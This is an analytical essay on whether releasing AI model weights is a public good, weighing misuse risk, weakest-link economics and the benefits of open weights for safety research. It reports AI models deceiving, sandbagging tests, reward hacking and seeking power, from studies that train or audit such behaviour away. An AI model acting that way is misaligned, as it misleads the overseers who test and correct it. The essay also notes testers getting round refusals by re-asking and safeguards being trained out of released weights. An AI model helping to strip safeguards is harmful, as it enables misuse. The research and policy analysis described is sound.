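# Open weights as a public good: what the benefits of openness do to the case for restraint and enforcement

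## Open weights and the argument that releasing them is a shared risk

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its developer also publishes the training data and code. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 are examples. The strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are closed, which means people use them through a company's servers and can't download them. Developers, governments and researchers disagree about whether the makers of very capable models should publish the weights.

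One side of that dispute describes release as a shared risk. Criminals can download a published model as easily as anyone, nobody can take it back, and a single careless developer is enough to release one. Restraint therefore achieves little unless all developers hold back. People who favour openness object that this description omits what the public gains from published weights: safety research, defensive capability, decentralization and a check on concentrated power. The shared-risk argument uses an idea from economics about how a group's protection depends on its members' efforts.

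### Weights, downloads and hosted access

Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training sets inside a model, and they hold practically everything the model has learned. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The code that runs a model is short by comparison and mostly standard, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

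Under hosted access, the weights stay with the provider, whose computers run the model and send back answers to users' requests. Because every request passes through its machines, the provider can watch for misuse, refuse service, ban an account, repair a faulty safeguard or withdraw the model. A model can move from hosted access to open weights in a day. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its hosted service on 23 October 2026 and promised the full weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and it released them that day. Moonshot could have cut off any user during the twelve days before the release, but since then it can cut off only people who still use its own servers.

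Developers who release a model's weights lose the safeguards that depend on controlling access, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. These safeguards include monitoring, user bans and classifiers (programs that flag dangerous requests). The model keeps any safeguards the developer trained into it, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, but someone who holds the weights can often train those out. Safeguards barely slowed AISI's own tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got round this by asking again.

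A release is also permanent, because deleting the original file leaves other people's copies intact, and anyone with a copy can share it. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability a month later can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and people with bad intentions are the least likely to. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for releasing models in tiers according to tested risk. Because a release cannot be undone, it concludes that a developer who cannot release a model safely should not release it at all.

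Releasing a model's weights differs from hosting it, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. People who download a model can't necessarily use it, because serving the weights takes computing infrastructure, as *Beyond Release* (2025) points out. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up about 2.8 terabytes, more than any home graphics card can hold. That obstacle shrinks with time, since other companies can host a copy for paying customers and small models keep improving. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in an August 2025 entry that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier of a year earlier or less. Hosting doesn't give a provider full control either. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, observes that users can probe and bypass a provider's safeguards, and that well-funded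 groups may steal the weights or train an imitation on the hosted model's answers. But a provider that notices abuse of its service can still act on it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models are months behind closed ones. If they were years behind, the dispute would matter little, because anything dangerous in them would be long familiar by the time they appeared. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in general ability by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on a common index to when the weights of a major open model with the same score were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, was 64 days behind on the day of its release. By 3 December 2026 it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since. The leading American open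 model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. Earlier releases fall in a similar range, with Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

The lag looks longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a score of 160 for GLM-5.3, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leading closed models had reached 171. They add that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

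In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, on which the earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks in which a model must complete a whole attack unaided. On one of these, a 32-step intrusion that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released a little under seven months before it. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks.

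These numbers differ partly because their end dates differ. AISI counted from one model's release to another's, whereas Epoch counted back from October, some weeks after GLM-5.3 came out. Raschka's two figures for Kimi show how much a few weeks can add.

The choice of task affects the measured lag more. Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months on its index of general capability between January and May 2026, and later found a lag of six to seven months on cyber. Developers may be widening that difference on purpose. Maier describes how Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. Such a cut lengthens the cyber lag without changing the general one.

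*How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. A likely reason is that developers, intentionally or not, tune their models to questions they can read, and that makers of open models have done this more. Raschka, for one, counts only publicly available closed models, and notes that a laboratory may have reached the same score earlier with a model it did not release. Both points suggest that the true lag is longer than the headline figures, though the longest estimate here is still under a year.

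### Public goods, externalities and a city wall

Economists call something a public good when one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to shut anyone out. Street lighting is a standard example. People benefit from a public good whether or not they contribute to it, so each has a reason to free ride, leaving others to pay. An externality is a benefit or harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it, as when a factory's smoke dirties the washing next door.

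Safety from the misuse of AI fits the definition of a public good. If no criminal has a model that can break into hospital networks, every hospital benefits, including those that did nothing to bring this about. A release that gives criminals such a model has an externality, because it harms hospitals that had no say in it. Commey writes the incentive of a private laboratory as π − χJ, where π is its profit from a release policy, J is the total harm that follows (with later harm discounted) and χ is the share of the harm that the laboratory itself bears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model earns the laboratory 10 and does harm of 100, of which the laboratory bears 5%. The laboratory gains 10 − 5 = 5 and so publishes the model, even though everyone together, including the laboratory, is worse off by 100 − 10 = 90.

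How bad free riding gets depends on how individual efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases in 1983, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with the defence of a city. Let x₁ and x₂ be the efforts of two builders.

- **Total effort:** x₁ + x₂. There is one wall, and its strength is the sum of the work put into it.
- **Weakest link:** min(x₁, x₂). The wall varies in height and the enemy comes over at the lowest point, so the smaller effort decides.
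- **Best shot:** max(x₁, x₂). There are several walls and only the highest one matters.

Varian was writing about the reliability of computer systems, but his model is general. The defence succeeds with probability P(F), where F is the parties' combined effort under whichever rule applies. Party i exerts effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit and gains vᵢ if the defence succeeds, so its expected payoff is P(F)·vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ. Each extra unit of combined effort raises the probability of success, but by less than the one before.

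Under total effort and best shot, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride. The group gets less protection than it would want, but one keen party can supply some for everybody. Under the weakest-link rule, one party can't do this, because raising one stretch of wall is useless while another stays low. Nobody gains by exceeding the smallest effort made by anyone else, so each party's best response is to match that minimum, up to the level it would choose if its effort alone decided the outcome.

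Three of Varian's results follow from this. First, any common level of effort from zero up to the lowest of the parties' preferred levels is an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing its effort alone. Second, the best equilibrium is at that lowest preferred level, so the party with the lowest benefit-cost ratio determines how much protection everyone gets. Third, protection falls when parties with differing costs join, because a larger group is more likely to include one whose cost of effort is very high.

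A small example shows how steep the fall can be. Suppose the probability of success is P(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ, success is worth 1 to every party, and four parties, A to D, have unit costs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. A party acting for itself adds effort until the marginal gain, e⁻ˣ, equals its unit cost c, so its preferred probability of success is 1 − c. The group's optimal probability is 1 minus the average unit cost.

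| Parties | Highest cost | Success in the best equilibrium | Success at the group's optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 90% | 90% |
| A, B | 0.2 | 80% | 85% |
| A, B, C | 0.5 | 50% | 73% |
| A, B, C, D | 1.0 | 0% | 55% |

The damage comes from the differences between the parties, not from their number. If every party had a cost of 0.2, the best equilibrium would give 80% regardless of how many parties there were, and 80% would also be the group's optimum. Varian proves this for identical parties in general, but people who cite the weakest link as a reason to fear any growth in the number of AI developers tend to leave this out. In this model, adding a developer with the same stakes and costs does no harm, but adding one who cares less about safety or loses more by holding back does.

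### The shared-risk argument, step by step

In the AI version of the wall argument, the builders are developers who are able to make a model of some dangerous level of capability. Their effort is restraint, which means not publishing the weights, or delaying or limiting the release. A developer that holds back may lose, for example, customers, outside contributors, prestige, or ground to a rival country. Success means that nobody uses a model of that level to do serious harm.

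1. Published weights reach everyone, including the few who want to do harm, and those few can remove the safeguards.
2. An attacker needs only one sufficiently capable model and will take it from whichever developer has been least restrained.
3. Safety from misuse therefore equals the smallest restraint shown by any developer, and one release undoes the restraint of all the others.
4. Nobody can reverse that release, so the others cannot repair the damage by being more careful afterwards.
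5. The developer who publishes collects the gains and bears only a small share of the harm, so some developer will probably find publishing worthwhile.
6. Safety therefore requires that all capable developers hold back, and if some are unwilling, something has to change their incentives.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. That step holds best for attackers who cannot build or steal a model of their own and who would do about equally well with any model above the threshold. It holds less well where models differ in ways that matter to the attacker, or where running the model is the hard part. The minimum also covers only developers who have reached the capability in question, so a university that publishes a small model does not undo anyone's restraint over a much stronger one.

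People have reasoned this way about real models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with unusual hacking ability, and a debate began over keeping such systems out of general circulation. By June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had made that debate irrelevant. In Uren's reading, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had already accepted that nobody could confine these capabilities to benign users, and were therefore telling organizations to prepare.

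The argument also needs the harm from a release to be large, which is disputed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls having written a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" had Mythos leaked in April. The evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same threshold and its weights had been public for over a month, yet little had visibly changed. After a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert largely stood by the claim but admitted to being nervous about it. GLM-5.3 was also a slightly weaker test than it seemed, since it scores 160 on Epoch's cyber index and Mythos Preview scores 165. If one release does only modest harm, the weakest-link rule still applies, but the loss is smaller and restraint is worth less trouble.

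### The developer who holds back alone

The conclusion is bleak for a single cautious developer. Party A from the example would like a 90% chance of safety, but in a game with D, which makes no effort, it cannot get one. If A still makes its preferred effort of 2.3 units, its payoff falls by 0.23 and the chance of safety remains zero. A does better by giving up, even though it values safety as much as ever. If efforts added up instead, A's work alone would secure the 90% chance for both.

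In August 2025, OpenAI was preparing to release the weights of gpt-oss-120b. In the company's tests of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its closed frontier model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that other open models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, performed comparably. On that measure, withholding gpt-oss-120b would have kept very little from anyone, despite its near-frontier score. The paper also notes that competitive and geopolitical pressures discourage a single developer from holding back.

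Restraint by one developer does gain time, though, which a single-round game cannot show. The time gained is the lag, which is between two and ten months, depending on the measure. Its length depends on how fast the least restrained competitor catches up. AISI regards this as a preparation period, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the safeguards.

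There is a more hopeful reading of the many equilibria. If all developers would hold back provided the others did, their problem is one of trust, and a visible first move may solve it. Varian shows that when one party moves first and the other can watch, only the best equilibrium remains, because the first mover knows that the second will match it as far as the second's own interest allows. Some developers of open models do seem willing to accept some sacrifice in order to hold back. Moonshot trimmed K3.1 Pro, and Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety work. Both companies still meant to publish, so their restraint was limited but not zero.

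However, a good example from the leader cannot raise anyone's effort above the level they prefer. Party D would lose by joining the other three at the group's optimum, because it would give up about 0.80 in effort for a benefit of 0.55. D would join only in return for a payment or under threat of a penalty, which is how the shared-risk argument leads from restraint by developers to enforcement by governments, including the liability rules that Varian goes on to compare.

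### The objection

Each developer's payoff in the game includes the value of avoiding misuse and what the developer itself loses by holding back, but not what other people lose when it withholds its weights. Yet the same AISI analysis that calls the risk of misuse persistent and irreversible also lists benefits of published weights. People can run a model without sending data to its maker, adapt it to a particular task, rely on a version that no provider can alter or retire, and do safety research that needs the weights themselves. Many of those who benefit had no part in the decision to publish, so these benefits are externalities, as the harms are, and a developer that thinks only of itself will neglect both. Once the benefits are counted, more restraint is no longer better by definition. A developer that publishes may be contributing something instead of shirking, and a rule that holds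 every developer to the strictest standard could leave the public worse off.

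## In what sense open weights are a public good

The disagreement over what the public gains from published weights intensified in July 2026. On 16 July, Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on its hosted service. The company conceded in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model trailed the strongest closed ones, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the US government were again seeking ways to stop American companies from using Chinese open models. Officials had considered several such measures in 2025, including a trade blacklist and an order making companies that host these models liable for security breaches, but colleagues who feared stifling innovation had blocked all of them.

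The administration publicly defended open weights in general but criticized Moonshot. Officials accused the company of copying Anthropic's Fable by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

### The letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organizations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, and that competition among providers lowers prices. In their view, customers who hold the weights control their own data and do not depend on one supplier. They also argue that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can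 examine. The signatories admit that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They want the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to invest in shared training data and wider access to computing power. They give no figures for the benefits they claim and rely mainly on an analogy with open-source software, which now underlies most of the internet.

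Masnick (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the leading makers of closed models, did not sign the letter at first. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Amazon and SpaceX also signed, and by 3 August Microsoft's page for the letter (2026) listed more than 270 signatories, not including Anthropic.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July, the day the Kimi K3 weights came out. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that stopping American businesses from using them would not prevent misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the people to worry about. He added, "Open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities are a public good." He agreed with the signatories about access, customer control and, for some uses,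 competition, but did not accept that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He asked for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, along with chip controls and action against large-scale distillation.

These positions match commercial interests fairly well. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits from every additional model that people run, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that nobody else has, and both were preparing to list on the stock market. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but denied that this was ever the goal.

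*Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) extends the suspicion to nearly every signatory. Nvidia also benefits if model-making is spread across companies too small to design their own chips. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing models. Academics need open models for their research, and Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, includes himself among them. OpenAI and Google are exceptions because they signed despite selling mostly closed models, though Artzi attributes some signatures to positioning or public relations. Because so many signatories have interests at stake, the number of signatures is poor evidence that the claims are true.

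The restrictions the signatories feared had not arrived by autumn. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that in August the White House left open models out of its voluntary scheme for reviewing closed models before release. By mid-October, it had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026).

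### A public good can be bad for the public

The phrase "public good" comes from the one leading laboratory that refused to sign the letter, and does not appear in the letter itself. It has two meanings that are easy to confuse. To an economist, a public good is non-rival and non-excludable, as street lighting is. Weights on a public website are non-rival because a million downloads leave the original intact, and non-excludable because nobody has to ask permission to download them. In ordinary speech, a public good is something that is good for the public.

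Neither meaning of "public good" implies the other. A dose of vaccine is good for the public, but only one person can have it and a clinic can refuse to give it. Instructions for making a nerve agent, once posted online, are as non-rival and non-excludable as street lighting, but they make the public worse off, so economists call them a public bad.

Amodei's remark draws on both meanings. The reason given for it is that such models cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and provide value to their users. This is partly an economic point about copying and partly a judgement of worth. The condition about dangerous capabilities is purely a judgement of worth, because a dangerous model is as easy to copy as a harmless one and as hard to keep from anyone.

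The economic properties can't settle the matter. Because a non-rival good can reach everyone at once, its total value is the sum of its effects on each person, v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ, and the definition doesn't require those terms to be positive. Suppose 1,000 honest users would each gain 1 from a model, and one criminal would use it to do harm H to other people. Publishing the weights is then worth 1,000 − H, ignoring the criminal's own gain. If a provider instead keeps the weights and refuses the criminal, but its prices and rules also shut out 400 honest users, hosted access is worth 600, whatever the value of H.

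If H is 300, publishing is worth 700 and is better than hosting. If H is 2,000, publishing is worth −1,000, and the public would be better off without the release. The weights are equally non-rival and non-excludable in both cases. Because nobody can be excluded, the model reaches the criminal as well as the 400 people whom a provider would have shut out.

### How hard it is to shut people out

Real releases are not perfectly non-excludable, and Kimi K3 is a hard case because of its size. Anyone can download its 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), but running the model is much harder. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models.

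That recommendation is for serving the model efficiently, and the minimum is much lower. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of the open-source model-serving program vLLM, reports that the model barely fits on a single machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips, and that it needs at least 16 B200s. Hyperstack (2026), a cloud company, got it running on 32 older H100 chips the day after the release, at a rental price of $64 an hour. Five hours would cost $320, and a year of continuous use about $560,000. Few individuals could keep the model running, but a small company or a criminal gang could afford it for a day. The cost excludes people by wealth, which has little to do with their intentions.

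Most people who use Kimi K3 will therefore go through a host. According to Willison, OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, offered it from seven providers on release day. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the user sends and $15 per million that the model writes. The chips these hosts use are rival, since each has limited capacity, and any host can refuse a customer. But that customer can try another host or rent chips, whereas the owner of a closed model can refuse a user access everywhere.

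A small model on a laptop is much closer to the textbook public good. The user already owns the hardware, and neither the developer nor a government can see what the model does. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* pointed out that a ban would be very hard to enforce even for the larger models, because companies can download and keep them. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models for consumer hardware matched the frontier of a year earlier. If that continues, the need for expensive chips will keep most people from a given level of capability for only about a year.

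Licences exclude people in a different way. Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. Almost every cloud platform that resells models is above that threshold, according to the blog Interconnected. Moonshot uses the clause to get a share of these companies' income, and Outlook Business reports that Moonshot has signed revenue-sharing deals with smaller platforms.

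Such a clause works on companies that have a registered address and something to lose in court. A criminal who downloads the weights can ignore it. The licence therefore makes the model excludable for some of the firms best placed to spread its benefits, but not for the people who worry advocates of restraint.

### What weights leave out

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, argue that open models will not become public goods in the way that open-source software did. They call weights "inert" on their own because using them takes chips, further training, software and engineers, which few people have. They compare an open model to a free library so large that readers have to hire a guide to find anything, so those who can't pay get little from it. Economists call a good with this kind of private cost an impure public good, or a club good if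 people who don't pay can be excluded altogether. Tan and colleagues want governments and other publicly accountable institutions to fund the computers that run open models and to host and maintain the models themselves.

The library comparison supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. They grant that the books remain true public goods, and by the same reasoning the weights do too, though people may have to pay for the service built on top of them. Commercial hosts have made that service easier to get, at least for anyone who can pay a few dollars per million tokens.

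Tan and colleagues reply that commercial hosting may not last and that companies can stop releasing models whenever they like. The point about future releases is hard to rebut. In May 2025, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had about 6 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, compared with 900,000 for Pythia and 29,000 for OLMo 2-7B, both from non-profit groups. The supply of new models therefore depends largely on the plans of a few companies.

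James Landay directs Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). In HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he agrees with the instinct behind the July letter but describes weights without training data or code as "open distribution", not an open model. People who have only the weights can run and modify a model, but they can't study how its training data shaped its cultural assumptions, check how fairly that data represents different populations, or reproduce the work. The institute wants developers to release the code, the tools and either the data or a thorough, auditable account of it. Landay also thinks universities should build leading systems themselves. A university institute has an interest in that conclusion, but the point about missing data doesn't depend on it.

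Landay's complaint is about which good the developer has supplied. A weights-only release gives everyone a working model but keeps the knowledge of how to make one private. This affects the balance of benefits and harms, because an attacker usually needs only a working model, while a scientist may also need the data and code.

### The objection as an argument

If open weights are at least an impure public good, the usual economic worry is that the market supplies too few of them. This worry can be raised as an objection to the shared-risk argument.

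1. Releasing capable weights brings large benefits to people other than the developer.
2. These external benefits exceed the external harms.
3. Developers decide mainly by their own gains and losses.
4. Developers therefore release too little.

The only part of this argument that is true by definition is that a developer that considers only itself gives external benefits no weight. The size of the benefits, how they compare with the harms, and developers' motives all need evidence. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs one more fact, which we can see by extending the earlier laboratory example. In that example, a release did harm of 100, of which the laboratory bore 5. Suppose the release also brings benefits of 130 to other people, and let the laboratory's profit from publishing vary. The profit is negative if publishing would lose the laboratory money, for instance because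 customers would stop paying for hosted access.

| Profit from publishing | Laboratory's payoff | Everyone's payoff | Laboratory's choice | Best choice for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 40 | Publish | Publish |
| −20 | −25 | 10 | Withhold | Publish |
| −60 | −65 | −30 | Withhold | Withhold |

The laboratory publishes if its profit from a release exceeds 5, but the release benefits society as a whole if that profit exceeds −30. A laboratory whose profit is between −30 and 5 withholds a model that it would be better to publish. Too few models are therefore released only if some real developers are in that range. If the benefits to others were 70 instead of 130, a release would benefit society only if the profit exceeded 30, and laboratories with profits between 5 and 30 would publish models that it would be better to withhold.

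Moonshot published Kimi K3, so it is evidently not in the range where a laboratory wrongly withholds weights. It also had commercial reasons to publish: Masnick suggests that Chinese companies release weights because this may be the best way to win users from the American leaders, and Moonshot's licence adds income from hosts. Closed laboratories could be in the range of wrongful withholding or below it. The more they earn from exclusive access, the more they lose by publishing. For some of them, this loss might be large enough that withholding would be best overall, even when the external benefits of publishing exceed the harms.

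Estimates of the benefits can also be too high. When competition from an open model forces a closed laboratory to cut its prices, much of what customers save is revenue that the laboratory loses, so only part of the saving is a net gain. That revenue may also pay for the next model. Artzi points out that open-source software relies mostly on contributed labour, whereas training a model takes costly hardware and energy. If the makers of open models distilled closed ones, as they have been accused of doing, they have been free riding on the closed laboratories' spending.

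The dispute is mainly about whether the external benefits exceed the harms. Amodei accepts that they do for models without dangerous capabilities and wants tests before release to decide the other cases. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Both call for evidence, but Amodei would hold back a very capable model until its test results are known, while the signatories would allow its release unless someone had shown harm.

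Whoever gathers the evidence has to measure what a release adds to the models people already have. A researcher or attacker who could have used GLM-5.2 gains from Kimi K3 only its improvement over GLM-5.2. That improvement may also differ between good and bad uses. In the week of the letter, British and American government testers jointly found that Kimi K3 was far behind other frontier models in cyber capability, though close to them in general ability. A release like that may add more for ordinary users than for hackers, and a single overall score would not show the difference.

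## Safety research that needs the weights

Safety research is the claimed benefit of open weights that bears most directly on the shared-risk argument, because a release that helps make AI safer could repay some of the risk it creates. Nvidia and the other signatories relied on this benefit in their July letter, adding that a broad community can build safeguards for open models and that closed ones can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. To justify publishing a very capable model on these grounds, four things have to be true:

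1. Some safety research needs a model's weights.
2. Hosted access, even generous access for vetted researchers, cannot replace them.
3. What researchers learn from open models also holds for the strongest closed ones.
4. The knowledge gained is worth more than what misusers gain.

### What the weights allow

Through a chat window, a researcher can only send text and read the model's reply. To produce that reply, the model turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recomputes them layer by layer using its weights. A researcher with the weights can read the activations at any layer, or change them partway through and see how that affects the answer.

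Activation steering, a common method, shows why this is useful. A researcher studying sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, might run the model on many sycophantic answers and many frank ones, then average the activations at some layer over each set. The difference between the two averages is a direction, v. While the model writes a new answer, the researcher replaces its activations h at that layer with h − αv, where α sets the size of the change.

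For illustration, this example uses activations with two numbers instead of thousands. If the sycophantic average is (3, 1) and the frank average is (1, 1), then v = (2, 0), and with α = 1 an activation of (2.5, 4) becomes (0.5, 4). If the model then flatters less and otherwise behaves as before, the researcher has evidence that this direction helps to cause the flattery, and could not have obtained that evidence by asking the model questions.

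Weights also make controlled retraining possible. A researcher can take two copies of a model, train them further on data that differ in one respect, and attribute any difference in behaviour to the difference in data. Some companies sell further training, or fine-tuning, of their closed models, but Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) point out in *The Use of Open Models in Research* that customers learn little or nothing about how the provider did the training. This weakens most scientific work that relies on such services.

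Another advantage of open weights is that a downloaded model stays the same. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes how providers change hosted models without renaming them and later retire them. Between March and June 2023, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on one test of recognizing prime numbers changed by up to 60%. Nobody can now repeat the GPT-3.5 comparison, because neither version is still available.

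A hosted product also surrounds the model with hidden instructions, filters and tools. When the product refuses a dangerous request, an outsider can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request. The difference matters for safety because someone who stole the weights would get the model without the filter.

Plenty of research can be done without the weights. Michaelov and colleagues accept that a closed model is enough to show that something is possible, and that it could in principle support reliable testing if providers kept versions fixed and disclosed more. They rule out closed models completely only for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by its internal workings, and they think open weights are only sometimes sufficient for that.

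### How much research uses them

Nobody seems to have counted how much safety research depends on open weights. The two closest counts cover research in general. One, by Miller and colleagues, examined about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned well-known open models, and found 258 that used the models in ways that required the weights. In 67% of these, researchers fine-tuned a model, and in 27% they examined its internals. In a comparison set of 137 papers that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing except send prompts. Many of the 550 papers mentioned a model without using it, so the 258 should not be read as a share of all research.

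The second count is much larger but is weaker evidence that researchers need the weights. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles for papers that used language models as a tool or studied them. Of the 45,125 such papers from the first half of 2026, 32,388 (72%) used at least one open-weight family. Many of those researchers may only have prompted an open model, as they would a closed one. Dunivin also attributes the recent growth to good Chinese models becoming available, not to a general turn towards open science.

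One experiment illustrates what the weights contribute. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. The work came from Anthropic, but the small models, which had between 2 and 7 billion parameters, came from Alibaba, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the non-profit Ai2.

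Five agents worked in parallel on each problem. An agent would propose a method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, receive a score and try again. On each test, the score was the fraction of the gap to perfection that the training had closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model whose score rises from 0.40 to 0.85 has closed 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 of the gap to 1.00. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests per problem with a geometric mean. With two tests at 0.75 and 0.48, the combined score is √(0.75 × 0.48) = 0.60. If either test shows no improvement, the combined score is zero, so an agent gains nothing by perfecting one test and ignoring the others.

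The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per problem. The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), 82% for deception and 26% for sycophancy, without measurable damage to the models' general abilities. For all ten problems, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. An outsider could not have run these hundreds of training experiments through a chat window. The code and models are public, so other researchers can repeat the experiments.

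Safety research sometimes needs the training data as well as the weights. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, investigated why Ai2's Olmo 3 had become more willing to comply with harmful requests after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. According to Ai2 (2026), Goodfire traced part of the change to individual pairs in which the response marked as better complied and the other did not, and then tested corrections to the data. It also found that the model had become more willing to write fan fiction in which flatulent characters kill fish, a change that few people would have thought to test for.

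Goodfire could do this because Ai2 publishes its training data and intermediate versions of its models. Landay's complaint about releases without data therefore applies to some safety research too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that alignment research benefits from open weights, but concedes that weights alone are not enough to reproduce a model's training.

### Access without publication

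Researchers who need to experiment on a model's weights may not need a copy of them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case that outside auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send queries. White-box access means full access to the model. The paper also describes an arrangement in which auditors can run any process they like on the model through an interface but can't copy its weights. The table shows part of the paper's comparison of these kinds of access. Gradients, in the second row, measure how a small change inside the model or in its input would alter the output.

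| What the auditor wants to do | Queries only | Remote experiments without copying | Full access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run test questions and manual attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search for weaknesses using gradients | No | Yes | Yes |
| Study internal mechanisms | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune the model to reveal dormant abilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copy the parameters | No | No | Yes |
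| Inspect the training data | No | No | No |

In principle, auditors could do nearly everything they do with weights through remote access. To protect against leaks, Casper and colleagues suggested specially built interfaces, secure research sites and legal obligations like those that auditors in other industries accept.

Companies have offered little of this in practice. *Black-Box Access* found that, as far as the public knew in early 2024, outside testers of the leading closed models had received query access and some documentation. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still described outside access to the internals of such models as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), from the same month, reported that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box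 access on a closed model. On open models, white-box access had proved the most useful kind for uncovering harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests). *AuditBench* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors with only black-box access could not pick out the sandbagging models.

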